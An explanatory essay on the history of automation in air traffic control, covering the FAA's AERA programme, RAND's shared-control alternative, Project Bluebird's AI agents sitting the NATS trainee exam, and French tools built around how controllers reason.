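# Human-automation partnership in air traffic control: national approaches and why controllers resisted some of them

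## How air traffic is controlled and which tasks a machine can take

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving in order, from the taxiway at one airport to the gate at another. Controllers do this largely by watching a display and talking to pilots over the radio. They have used computers since the 1960s, at first to process flight plans and radar returns. Engineers, psychologists, managers and controllers' unions have disagreed ever since about how much more of the job computers should do. Some wanted a machine that separates aircraft by itself, and others wanted one that helps a person do it. Countries with similar traffic problems built quite different systems, and controllers rejected some of them and reshaped others.

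### Who controls what

Three kinds of controller handle an airline flight in turn. Tower controllers direct aircraft on the taxiways and runways, and in the air just after take-off and just before landing. *Flight to the Future* (1997), the first of two National Research Council reports on control-room automation for the US aviation authority, describes their eyes as their most important resource. Approach controllers sit in a radar room and manage the airspace around a busy airport, where aircraft constantly climb and descend and arrivals must form an evenly spaced line for the runway. En-route controllers, whom Europeans often call area controllers, handle the rest of the climb, the cruise and the start of the descent.

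Tower and approach controllers spend most of the day sequencing aircraft. *The Area Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes en-route work as dominated by finding and solving conflicts, which are predicted losses of the minimum distance between two aircraft. En-route work also requires less talking. A flight that encounters no other traffic may exchange only two calls with the controller, one on entering the airspace and one on leaving, so an en-route controller can handle more aircraft at a time than a tower controller. Because en-route control involves many aircraft and a problem that looks like geometry, it was the natural target for people who wanted a machine to separate traffic.

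The body that controls air traffic in a country or region is called an air navigation service provider. In the United States it is a government agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA (2026) workforce plan, released in May, covers how the agency hires, trains and schedules its controllers. France's provider, the Direction des services de la navigation aérienne (DSNA), is also a state body and is part of the civil aviation authority. Britain's en-route provider is NATS, a company in which the government holds a large stake. NATS (2015) reported more than 5,000 flights a day through UK airspace, and one of its main centres is at Swanwick in southern England. Germany's provider is DFS Deutsche Flugsicherung, a company owned by the federal government, except in the upper airspace over the north-west of the country. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles traffic above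 24,500 feet there and over Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, operates the centre for the four states.

### One flight through one sector

Each en-route centre divides its airspace into sectors small enough for one controller or a pair to handle. Before departure, the airline files a flight plan with the route and level it wants. The centre's computer sends this data ahead to the sectors on the route, where it appears as a flight strip. The strip is a slip of paper, or its electronic equivalent, with one flight's data and the controller's notes. Once the aircraft is within radar cover, its transponder answers the ground station with an identity code and an altitude. The computer matches the code to the flight plan and labels the aircraft's symbol on the display with its call sign, altitude and ground speed.

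A full sector team has an executive controller and a planning controller. The executive speaks to pilots, issues instructions and keeps the aircraft in the sector apart. The planner works some minutes further ahead, agreeing with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave, and looking for problems before they reach the executive. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* illustrates both roles with an imaginary flight, IVB995, which is at flight level 320 (roughly 32,000 feet) and whose crew want to climb to 400. Before IVB995 arrives, the planner sees that another aircraft is already at level 400 and will leave the sector at the same point, so the planner sets IVB995 an exit level of 380. Because a third aircraft, at level 360, will cross IVB995's path, the planner also advises the executive to clear IVB995 only to 340 at first.

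The plan changes a few minutes after the crew check in and start to climb, when the executive notices that IVB995 is climbing fast enough to get above the crossing aircraft in good time. The two controllers talk it over, the pilot confirms that the aircraft can keep up the rate, and the executive clears it to level 380. The executive also sees that a more direct route onward would let the flight reach its preferred level sooner, and the planner telephones the next sector and obtains that route. Once IVB995 is clear of the aircraft at level 400, it gets the level its crew asked for.

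As a flight nears the sector boundary, the executive controller offers it to the next sector with a few keystrokes. The receiving controller accepts it with another keystroke when the sector can handle the extra traffic, and the first controller tells the pilot which frequency to call.

The arithmetic is simple. The better outcome came from noticing a climb rate that nobody had planned for, and from two people each knowing what the other intended. According to SKYbrary, the planner and executive have equal authority unless local rules differ, and they often catch errors by watching each other's work, though this is not part of either's formal duties. American centres call the two positions radar and radar associate. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* lists "ensure separation" as the first duty of both and makes the whole team responsible for the sector. In quiet periods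 one person does both jobs. SESAR JU's *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing* describes a newer European arrangement in which one planner serves two executives. Because the two jobs overlap so much, a computer that takes over part of one also changes the other.

### A conflict in numbers

The separation minimum is the least distance that the rules allow between two aircraft. For American en-route radar control, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles below 60,000 feet; approach controllers may use 3 miles when the aircraft are close to the radar. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 and generally 2,000 feet above that. Two aircraft need to meet only one of these minimums, so they lose separation only when they are closer than both. The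 National Research Council compares the protected space around each aircraft to a hockey puck, wide and flat.

Take two aircraft at the same level, each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, on tracks that cross at right angles. One is 80 nautical miles from the crossing point and the other 84. They start 116 miles apart, and nothing on the display looks alarming. After *t* minutes they have 80 − 8*t* and 84 − 8*t* miles left to run, so by Pythagoras the distance *d* between them is given by

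$$d^2=(80-8t)^2+(84-8t)^2=128t^2-2624t+13456$$

The distance between the aircraft is smallest when $t=2624/256=10.25$ minutes. The leading aircraft is then 2 miles past the crossing point and the other is 2 miles short of it, so they are $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}=\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 nautical miles, apart. They are less than 5 miles apart for about 44 seconds.

After 10 minutes the leading aircraft is at the crossing point and the other is 4 miles away, but the gap keeps shrinking for another 15 seconds, so a calculation that stops at the crossing point overstates the minimum separation. SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry* gives controllers the rule of thumb that two aircraft flying at equal speeds on tracks at right angles lose about 30 per cent of their separation after the first has crossed. To keep 5 miles at the closest point, the follower has to be a little over 7 miles back when the leader crosses.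 The loss grows as the tracks come nearer to head-on, reaching half at a crossing angle of 120 degrees.

### Four functions in one conflict

Controlling air traffic requires gathering information, detecting conflicts between aircraft, choosing a solution and carrying it out. A machine can take over any one of these tasks and leave the rest to the controller.

Computers took over much of the information gathering long ago. Radar, transponders and flight-plan processing supply the positions, levels, speeds and routes in the example, but controllers still get some important information by voice, such as a pilot's request to climb or avoid a storm.

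Detection means picking out the pair of aircraft in conflict from all the other pairs in the sector. A sector with 15 aircraft contains 105 pairs. According to SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, controllers look first for aircraft at the same level, discard the pairs that plainly cannot meet, and work out the closest distance only for the few that remain. A climbing aircraft takes more care because the controller has to check its present level, its final level and every level between, and judge whether it will reach the planned level before it leaves the sector. SKYbrary calls detection arguably the most complex part of the job, and says solving a conflict is relatively straightforward once somebody has seen it.

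Conflicts are hard to forecast because wind can change an aircraft's speed over the ground. The calculation above assumed that both speeds would hold for ten minutes. If a headwind slows the following aircraft by 20 knots, the two pass about 5.3 miles apart and there is no conflict. If a tailwind adds 24 knots, both arrive at the crossing point at the same moment. SKYbrary lists winds of 50 to 100 knots among the reasons why controllers miss conflicts, and the same uncertainty affects software. A tool that looks far ahead must either warn about some pairs that would have passed safely or miss some real conflicts.

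A conflict detection tool predicts conflicts some minutes ahead and shows them to the controller. European control rooms have two main types. Medium-term conflict detection automatically compares the planned trajectories of all flights and puts a warning in the label. The tactical controller tool usually checks a pair of aircraft that the controller has selected, and projects their present motion forward. SKYbrary's *Closest Point of Approach (CPA)* points out that the medium-term tool is likely to be wrong if nobody has updated the trajectory, and the tactical tool if an aircraft turns or changes speed. Keeping the trajectories up to date adds to the controller's work, because the controller has to enter instructions into the computer as well as give them to the pilot.

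Conflict resolution means choosing a change in heading, level or speed that removes the conflict, and there are several good options. One aircraft could move 1,000 feet up or down for a few minutes, if a level is free. A small change of speed would also work, given enough time. Or the controller could turn the following aircraft towards the leader's present position, so that it passes behind the leader. An immediate 5-degree turn in that direction increases the closest distance from 2.8 to about 7.9 miles, while a 5-degree turn the other way reduces it to 2.2 miles. According to SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving*, a turn will solve nearly any conflict but usually lengthens the flight, a speed change barely disturbs the flight plan but needs monitoring, and a short cut may solve one conflict and create another.

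Software that detects conflicts has to be accurate, while software that resolves them also has to produce solutions that controllers find acceptable. A prediction that two aircraft will pass within 5 miles of each other is right or wrong, even if no one can be sure at the time. A resolution can be safe and still not be the one the controller would have chosen, because of a third aircraft, a neighbouring controller's habits, or a preference for settling matters early.

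The executive usually carries out the solution by voice, giving the pilot an instruction. The pilot reads it back, and the executive listens for mistakes and then watches the display to see that the aircraft turns. Pilots sometimes mishear or cannot comply. The alternative to voice is data link, which sends the instruction to the cockpit as a digital message.

### Levels and dimensions of automation

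The National Research Council panel defined automation as a device or system that does, partly or fully, what a person used to do. This covers everything from the automatic handover between sectors to a machine that runs a whole sector. To distinguish degrees of automation, the panel's 1997 report reproduced a ten-level scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the crossing aircraft.

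| Level | What the computer does | With the crossing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The controller works out a solution alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every workable turn, level and speed |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists two or three |
| 4 | Suggests one | Proposes 5 degrees left for the follower |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the turn when the controller agrees |
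| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Sends the turn unless the controller stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends the turn and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Sends the turn; the controller can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Sends the turn and may or may not report it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Separates the pair with no controller involved |

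A year later, in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the panel found the scale too narrow. It kept the ten levels for the selection of decisions and actions, and added separate dimensions for acquiring information and implementing actions. A system ranks high on information acquisition if it filters out irrelevant data, sends data to the people who need it, turns raw data into useful quantities such as the time until two aircraft meet, gives a confidence estimate, checks its sensors against one another, and responds to flexible requests. Implementation is either manual or automatic. This distinction applies only at the lower decision levels, since at the higher ones the machine acts anyway. The panel meant the scales as qualitative guides, so the step from level 3 to level 4 need not equal the step from 6 to 7.

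Detection belongs under the information dimension here, because picking out a pair of aircraft is filtering and computing the time until they meet transforms data. A warning tool therefore ranks fairly high on information but at level 1 on decisions, because it only marks the pair, while the controller finds the solution and speaks to the pilot. An advisory tool that proposes "5 degrees left" is at level 4 on decisions. Implementation is manual if the controller reads the proposal out over the radio and automatic if one keystroke sends it by data link. In the second case, the tool differs little from one at level 5.

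Full automation, in which the machine detects and resolves conflicts and issues instructions without a controller's approval, begins at level 7, with information and implementation also automatic. The 1997 report described such a system as one extreme, in which computers on the ground keep aircraft apart through a data link to the computers on board. Level 6 is a borderline case because the machine does not need the controller's approval, but the controller has a few seconds to stop the instruction.

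Two systems can be equally difficult to engineer and still leave the controller with very different jobs. A program that filters and rearranges everything on the display may never suggest a turn, while a much simpler one could send turn instructions to aircraft without the controller asking.

Four positions on how to divide the work between controller and machine have shaped the systems that countries built. Advocates of full automation want the machine to find conflicts, solve them and instruct the aircraft, so that traffic can grow beyond what a controller's attention allows. French researchers developed tools, modelled on how controllers reason, that select and arrange the information relevant to a problem and leave the decision to the controller. A third approach shares the traffic, with the machine handling particular conflicts or flights and the controller handling the rest, and the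 division can change from minute to minute. Those who want the controller in command accept strong aids but insist that a person keeps authority over the separation of aircraft and can step in when the aids fail. The National Research Council panel started from the same premise.

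## The case for full automation

The argument for full automation begins with the limit on how many aircraft a controller can watch, talk to and think ahead for at once, which opponents also accept. When a sector fills up, managers usually split it and open another position, but each split helps less than the one before.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose every flight costs the controller *f* minutes of fixed work, such as the first call and the handover, and *w* minutes of work that builds up over the crossing, such as looking for conflicts. If managers cut the sector into *k* slices along the route, each controller still does all the fixed work for every flight but only a share of the rest. The most flights an hour that the slices can take is then

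$$N=\frac{60}{f+w/k}$$

If each flight requires one minute of fixed work from every controller who handles it, plus two minutes of work that they can divide among themselves, one controller can handle 20 flights an hour. Two controllers can handle 30, four can handle 40, and no number of controllers can handle more than 60. These figures are illustrative, but some such ceiling exists wherever each new sector boundary adds a handover. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982), written for the US Congress, accepted that shrinking the sectors had practical limits.

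Controllers' limited attention also makes flights less efficient. They cannot negotiate every flight individually, so neighbouring centres agree fixed levels and routes that keep whole streams of traffic apart, whether or not any two aircraft would meet. The FAA's *The AERA Concept* (1981) gives the example of flights from La Guardia to Washington, which burned 7 or 8 per cent more fuel because they had to stay at 16,000 to 17,000 feet instead of their most efficient altitude of 24,000 to 26,000. The agency calculated that, without the restriction on one airway in the north-east, aircraft would conflict with the traffic above them only one per cent of the time. A machine that could coordinate each flight separately would resolve those conflicts and let the other aircraft climb.

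Advocates add that a computer can solve the separation problem. A controller can cope with the 105 pairs of aircraft in a sector of 15, but 100 aircraft spread over several sectors make 4,950 pairs, which is too many for a person to check but easy for a computer. The FAA's engineers expected a computer to look 10 to 30 minutes ahead over such a region and finish the calculation in far less time than an aircraft takes to cross it.

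Supporters of full automation also expected fewer mistakes. *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System*, a chapter of an assessment that OTA completed in December 1981, attributes about 60 per cent of losses of separation to controllers' errors, such as forgetting, inattention and poor coordination. Repetitive work that needs constant vigilance suits a computer better than a person. Automation could prevent at most that 60 per cent, and any new software errors would reduce the gain.

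The expected savings also favoured automation. The same chapter estimates a fuel saving of about 3 per cent for domestic airlines, worth $250 million a year, and a staff saving of $300 million. The staff figure was calculated by taking the $375 million that the en-route centres cost to run in 1979, adding 60 per cent for traffic growth, and assuming that automation would halve the total.

The weak point in this case was the assumption that en-route sectors held traffic back. OTA's review found that a shortage of airport capacity would be the main limit on growth, so faster en-route traffic might only reach a queue sooner. It also found that the FAA's traffic forecasts had tended to be too high. Some observers added that the computers of the early 1970s had slowed the growth of the controller workforce but had saved fewer posts than the FAA expected.

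### AERA, from warnings to automatic instructions

The most ambitious attempt to act on the argument was AERA (Automated En Route Air Traffic Control). The FAA sponsored it, and MITRE, a federally funded research organisation, did most of the development. MITRE had begun in 1958 as the integrator of SAGE, an American air-defence network designed to steer interceptors automatically. Gary Nelson, an engineer who worked at MITRE on AERA and the computers it needed from 1984 to 1993, describes how that background carried over into civil control in *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (2024).

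In the FAA's 1981 concept, the computer predicts each aircraft's trajectory from the route and level in its flight plan, its type and weight, and the winds. It compares that trajectory with those of all the other aircraft in a planning region several sectors wide. If two aircraft will come too close, it looks for a change that removes the conflict and disturbs the flight plans as little as possible. It has to resolve conflicts and share out any delay at a busy airport together, because a turn that prevents a conflict also changes an arrival time.

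Once the computer has a workable plan, it sends each clearance to the cockpit by data link or synthetic voice and checks that the crew has acknowledged it. It then monitors whether the aircraft follows the plan. If one aircraft strays, the computer may revise the clearances of several others.

Controllers would manage the system, and could inspect any plan and step in at any stage. They would still handle emergencies, severe weather, conflicts that the software could not resolve, and other jobs that the FAA's engineers did not expect to reduce to algorithms. Because the designers knew that nobody could suddenly take over a crowded region by hand, they proposed that AERA continuously calculate backup clearances and store them outside the centre. If the centre failed, other facilities would transmit these clearances, and traffic would thin out until controllers could separate it with whatever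 equipment still worked.

The FAA planned to reach full automation in three stages. AERA 1 would predict trajectories and warn of conflicts, and the controller would solve them. AERA 2 would also propose solutions. AERA 3 would choose a solution and issue the clearance itself, with no human controller working the sector. On Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, decisions would move from level 1 to about level 4 and then to level 7 or higher. The 1985 edition of the FAA's modernisation plan, which Nelson quotes, scheduled AERA 1 to be in operation in 1993 and both later stages by 2000. Klein's *The Human Air Traffic Management Role* describes MITRE research on highly automated control for 2010 and beyond.

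Nelson estimated that about 150 people were working on AERA at MITRE around 1990. They wrote specifications, built prototypes and discussed each phase with a team of controllers. For AERA 3, Nelson's colleague William Niedringhaus developed a solver that used linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice within limits that can be drawn as straight lines or flat surfaces. In his solver, the flat surfaces bounded the parts of the airspace that an aircraft's track could use.

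The same mathematics gives each limit a "shadow price", the amount by which the total cost would fall if the limit were loosened by one unit. Nelson wanted to use these prices to coordinate sector control with the management of traffic flows across the country. Crowded airspace would have a high shadow price, and flights would be planned around it. The idea was never developed beyond a sketch.

Nelson admits that ending human control of sectors was a sensitive subject for controllers. He thinks MITRE had some success persuading those on the AERA 3 team that supervising the machine would be better than making every split-second decision themselves.

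### Did the 1981 strike start it?

Domogala gives a different account of the programme's origin in *Back To The Future*, an article on the website of IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations. It dates the launch of AERA 3 to 1981, after the American controllers' union, PATCO, went on strike and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers. Domogala writes that if the project succeeded, it would "simply replace those pesky and disruptive controllers".

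AERA predates the strike, which began on 3 August 1981. The FAA's concept document is dated 24 March of that year and refers to an AERA programme already under way. MITRE had produced an operational concept for AERA in May 1979 and studies of controller productivity in 1971 and 1976. One of Nelson's colleagues showed him a 1973 report that anticipated AERA 3.

The strike may still have made automation more attractive. The FAA released the modernisation plan that included AERA in January 1982, five months after the walkout, when its workforce was much smaller. But the agency had wanted fewer controllers per flight before the strike. Its March document lists higher controller productivity among the reasons for AERA, along with fuel savings, traffic growth and safety. None of this shows that the FAA set out to punish or replace a union, and the federation's article cites no document that does.

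### RAND's alternative: shared control

The FAA also paid for one of the sharpest criticisms of its plan. Robert Wesson and colleagues at the RAND Corporation completed *Scenarios for Evolution of Air Traffic Control* in November 1981, and OTA reprinted their conclusions the following year. Wesson's team agreed that adding ever more controllers would eventually be counterproductive, but not that the answer was to take the controller out of routine decisions.

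Wesson and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon build software that handled unusual events, stayed stable as conditions changed and almost never failed. Without such software, people would have to take over in some of the worst situations, and there was no conclusive evidence that they could. They also warned that "the better AERA works, the more complacent its human managers may become". They accepted that AERA might double productivity in high-altitude sectors, but those sectors were the simplest, and the real bottlenecks were elsewhere. By the time AERA arrived, they expected the workforce to have almost doubled anyway.

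The proposed alternative, shared control, used the same components as AERA: a data link, planning software, automatic execution of plans, and monitoring of each aircraft's track. AERA would combine them into a single system that solved problems and occasionally prompted a person for help, whereas shared control would keep them as separate modules. The controller would decide when to use each module, adjust its settings and choose which jobs to hand over. For example, a controller might use the automation to keep a steady stream of overflights apart while personally guiding arrivals around a storm. The FAA could also introduce the modules one at a time and let controllers influence the design as they learned.

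Under shared control, the machine would still have had primary responsibility for routine separation, and OTA thought the final level of automation would be very close to AERA's. The FAA answered that it could not achieve the necessary improvements piecemeal. It also argued that beyond a certain point it was unsound to back up an automatic system with a less reliable human one. That is a good argument if the machine is more reliable in unusual situations as well as routine ones, which RAND doubted. Neither side had a working system that could settle the question.

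RAND also warned that the plan left little room for missteps, and that if it failed, the country would end up with a later and more expensive version of the system it already had.

### Why AERA ended

AERA needed the Advanced Automation System (AAS), a new generation of computers and displays for the control centres. Congress cancelled the wider AAS programme in 1994, and AERA 3 ended with it. Nelson, who had helped analyse the system's costs and benefits, says the people involved never reached a clear consensus on what went wrong.

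His own explanation starts with the FAA's promise that modernisation would save taxpayers money. The analysis found that it would not. Each sector's larger, three-part displays, with their own processors, would cost more to maintain than one screen and a strip printer. The plan would also merge about 180 terminal facilities into roughly 23 centres. Because controllers' pay depended on the traffic at their facility, employing fewer of them would not necessarily reduce the wage bill. At best, the changes in staff and maintenance costs would cancel out, and the FAA would still have to buy the system.

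Most of the benefits would have gone to airlines and other airspace users, who would have flown more direct routes at better levels. Nelson's team found that these benefits easily exceeded the costs, even after allowing for overruns. In 1987 the team predicted a much higher purchase cost than the FAA did, and Nelson remembers that the official figure in 1994, on the order of $3 billion, was very close to that prediction. He no longer has the exact results, and he is defending work that he took part in. Even so, his account explains how Congress could cancel a programme whose benefits exceeded its costs, because Congress was looking at the federal budget rather than at the benefits to users.

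Domogala draws on the same memoir to argue that AERA's problems still apply to automation today. This is the federation's interpretation, and it differs from Nelson's in several places. Domogala quotes Nelson's "No" on budget savings but omits the finding that the wider benefits outweighed the costs. Domogala also writes that the planners forgot about contingencies and that large terminal facilities would have had to stay open, staffed by controllers. In the memoir, Nelson favoured the option of keeping some large facilities as backups.

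The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is onboard equipment that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Nelson recalls that it played a large role in the AERA 3 concept, because engineers supposed that aircraft could look after their own short-range safety. OTA's 1981 assessment described collision avoidance equipment as something to use only after every other means of separation had failed. A system that relied on TCAS for ordinary separation would have had no backup left if TCAS failed. Nelson does not say that this worried Congress.

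Satellite navigation is a poor explanation for the cancellation, because the FAA's 1982 plan had no role for satellites, an omission OTA criticised at the time. Nelson mentions the vulnerability of GPS in connection with later surveillance equipment, while Domogala links it to today's jamming and spoofing.

No one had settled who would be accountable for an accident under AERA 3, either. Nelson's approach gave machines the fastest and most local decisions and people the slower, wider ones, and divided accountability the same way. In his closing remarks on accountability, Nelson regrets that research on the human role stopped when the programme did, though Domogala quotes the remarks as a caution about automation.

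Very little of AERA reached the control room. By 2011, the only function Nelson knew to be in use was a version of the flight plan probe, which detects conflicts. In 1998 the National Research Council discussed the automated conflict probe as an aid to long-range planning, a much smaller job than AERA 3 would have given the machine. The FAA replaced its en-route computers in separate projects, nearly two decades later than originally scheduled. RAND's prediction of a late and expensive version of the old system was nearly right, though Nelson blames the outcome on the way the work broke up after 1994, not on the goal of full automation.

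### ARC 2000 and the claim that nobody really tried

In Europe, EUROCONTROL's experimental centre near Paris explored a similar goal in a project called ARC 2000. Its solver represented each planned flight as a tube through space and time, wide enough to allow for small deviations. If two tubes stayed far enough apart, so would the aircraft inside them. When a new flight arrived, the solver kept the existing tubes fixed and searched for the cheapest route that avoided them all.

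Handling aircraft one at a time split one large problem into a series of smaller ones, but it made the result depend on the order of arrival. If two aircraft were on crossing routes, the first would keep its route and the second would make the whole detour, even if a slight turn by each would have been more efficient. In heavy traffic, a new aircraft might have no clear route, even though moving one of the earlier flights slightly would have opened a gap.

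In *On-line Handling of Air Traffic* (1994), a textbook for NATO's aerospace research group, the European specialists Benoit, Garcia-Avello and colleagues called full automation conceivable but not feasible at the time. They wanted computers to advise a controller who would "remain sovereign in the control loop". They had the impression that people had never seen even the FAA's programme as fully realistic, partly because its developers and potential users did not understand each other well.

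*Failures in the automation of air traffic control*, a paper from ENAC, the French civil aviation school, sets out to list every attempt to automate air traffic control and to show that none was serious. If that is right, past failures are weak evidence about whether a machine could do the job.

AERA is the hardest case for this claim. It was a serious programme by most standards, with years of preparatory studies, 150 people at one organisation and a place in the national modernisation plan. But AERA 3 never controlled real traffic. Nelson concedes that there was no prototype that could test his two main ideas, human supervision and an automatic link between sector control and traffic flow management. Congress ended the programme before anyone could find out whether it worked, so the cancellation doesn't show that the technology failed.

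The French argument is therefore sound on the technical question, but AERA's history is still evidence that full automation is hard to keep funded. Most of the savings could not appear until the control centres had new computers, a data link was in widespread use and a great deal of software was finished, and Congress had to keep paying in the meantime. Any country that tried again would have to show results earlier, and the cheapest way to do that is in a simulator.

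### AI agents take the trainees' exam

Project Bluebird is a British partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. It has built a digital twin of the UK's en-route airspace, a detailed simulator in which software agents can practise controlling traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) gives its top speed as 200 times real time, so an agent can get through a week of traffic in less than an hour.

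Academic researchers have usually tested AI agents on simplified traffic and scored them on simple measures. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, instead used the practical exam from the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. The exam has three exercises of about 30 minutes each, which the agents had not seen, set in Medway, a fictional sector that NATS designed to be challenging. The agent must keep aircraft apart by at least the usual separation minimum and get each one to the level agreed with the next sector.

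Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took it. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from training materials and interviews with experts. It uses one set of rules to keep aircraft apart and another to shorten their routes and get them to their cruising levels. Falcon plans each flight as a series of points and levels, then improves the plans with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many variations, favours the better ones and searches again around them.

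An instructor watched each run and wrote a report on it, and a certified assessor used the reports to decide whether each skill was satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill, but there is no fixed pass mark. In the table, "yes" means the assessor judged the skill satisfactory.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
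| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The grades depend on human judgement, so the team checked whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was well above chance, with a Kendall's W of 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They were about as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees.

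Both agents failed in January, but passing had not been the aim, according to a 2025 article published by CANSO, the trade association of air navigation service providers. The reports showed the developers what to fix. Hawk had missed agreed exit levels in three cases and had not always planned for the wider traffic picture, so the developers changed it to find conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. By August, Hawk met the standard in everything except safety.

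The assessor noted that aircraft under both agents had stayed the required distance apart, but the agents had not ensured that separation. Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that remain safe even if they never give another one. Suppose an aircraft has to climb through the level of another, and the computer predicts that it will get above in time. An agent that clears it for the whole climb relies on it climbing as fast as predicted. A careful controller first clears it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, where it can safely stay, and allows the rest of the climb once the two are certain to be clear of each other.

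This complicates the claim that separation is a computable problem. A computer can easily calculate how far apart two aircraft will pass if the prediction is right. But controllers also require a plan to be safe when the wind changes or a pilot responds late, and Carvell and colleagues are still working out how to express that in numbers. The difficulty may lie in specifying what controllers want, since Hawk improved quickly wherever assessors could describe a fault precisely, though it still had its most important fault as of August 2025.

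A pass would not have shown that an agent was ready for live traffic. The basic course is an early stage of a controller's training, and the exam left out two of its six skills, radio communication and human factors. The agents sent their instructions straight to the simulator, so nobody could mishear them. Most agreements with neighbouring sectors were already in place, and the developers could switch off the wind if an agent could not handle it. Each test also covered only 90 minutes of traffic, far too little to reveal the rare failures that concerned RAND.

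The simulator is reasonably faithful. When the team replayed trainees' instructions in it, fewer than 8 per cent of aircraft in any exercise ended up more than 2.5 miles or 500 feet from their original paths, although those paths came from the training college's simulator, not from real flights.

The project has since run a more realistic trial, reported in the magazine Aerospace America, in which a more advanced agent controlled recorded traffic in the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet. Human controllers handled recorded traffic in the sector above and then commented on the agent's work. The Alan Turing Institute called the results promising, and the project planned live trials for 2026.

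Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation made controllers' decisions for them. They considered EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype the closest, but it was not yet in service and used hand-built rules of thumb instead of recent AI methods. Bluebird's simulator may first be used to train controllers and support their decisions, both uses that Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) also describes the project as work on modelling and decision support, which is closer to AERA 2 than to AERA 3.

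## Tools modelled on the controller's reasoning in France

When France began to computerise its civil air traffic control in 1961, a team of psychologists joined the engineers. Their task was to fit the new system, CAUTRA (Coordinateur Automatique du Trafic Aérien, or automatic air traffic coordinator), to the way controllers worked.

From 1969, André Bisseret's team of psychologists was based at IRIA, the French state institute for research in computing and automation. Computer scientists there distrusted the psychologists and did not see why they belonged in a technical field. The two groups quarrelled, misunderstood each other and missed chances to work together. The psychologists still built their research around the user and the interface, two notions that designers now take for granted.

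Poirot-Delpech (2009) wrote the history of CAUTRA as a kind of biography, on the ground that once a machine works, its design looks obvious and engineers forget the circumstances and disputes behind it. The quarrel at IRIA was partly about territory, but it also raised the question of whether designers should start from what a computer can calculate or from what controllers do.

### Licklider's symbiosis, and what the French meant by the word

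In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He took the term from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close union, and gave the example of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. Licklider had recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on finding, converting and plotting data to get into a position to think. In a symbiosis the computer would do that preparation, while the person would set the goals, frame the questions and judge the answers.

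Licklider distinguished human-computer symbiosis from semi-automatic systems, which designers had meant to be fully automatic and in which people did whatever had proved too hard to automate. By that test, the controllers in the American AERA 3 plan, left with emergencies and storms, would not have been partners. Licklider also thought the partnership might be temporary, because machines might one day think better without people.

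In a symbiosis approach to air traffic control, the machine supports the controller's own reasoning and the two together perform better than either alone. ERATO (En-Route Air Traffic Organizer), which CENA, the French research centre for civil aviation, was already working on in 1991, fits the first part of that description well. But its designers, Gaillard and Leroux, used the word differently in *Improving Air Traffic Control* (1994). They wrote of a "deep symbiosis between design and validation", meaning that the analysis that justifies each tool also supplies the criteria for testing it. Leroux repeated the phrase, adding theoretical work on how controllers think, in a paper that EUROCONTROL (1996) published in the proceedings of a workshop in Luxembourg. He and Gaillard used the terms joint system and cooperation for the controller and the tools together.

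ERATO's designers did not compare it to Licklider's symbiosis in either paper. The comparison fits in that the machine prepares the problem and the person solves it. But ERATO's designers deliberately kept for the controller some of the work that a computer could do faster, whereas Licklider wanted to hand over all such work.

### Automating less than the technology allows

French planners in the early 1990s wanted a fifth version of CAUTRA to double the system's capacity by 2005 and make it significantly safer. Gaillard and Leroux accepted the goal but did not think full automation could achieve it, at least for the next two or three decades, because nobody had shown that full automation was feasible.

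Until air traffic control was fully automated, controllers would still have to make decisions, even if only intermittently. They would have to make them well, often when something had gone wrong. That takes practice, which controllers lose if a tool does their thinking on ordinary days. Gaillard and Leroux concluded that designers might have to automate less than was technically possible.

For years, designers had tried to reduce human error by giving operators a smaller role in the system. Gaillard and Leroux argued that operators then have to understand the automation's behaviour as well, while losing touch with the underlying process, and that the new mistakes have worse consequences than the old ones. They preferred a system that tolerates errors to one that tries to remove the people who make them.

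The reasoning resembles RAND's objection to AERA, but while RAND wanted controllers to choose which jobs to hand over, the French designers wanted to withhold a function even from controllers who might like to have it.

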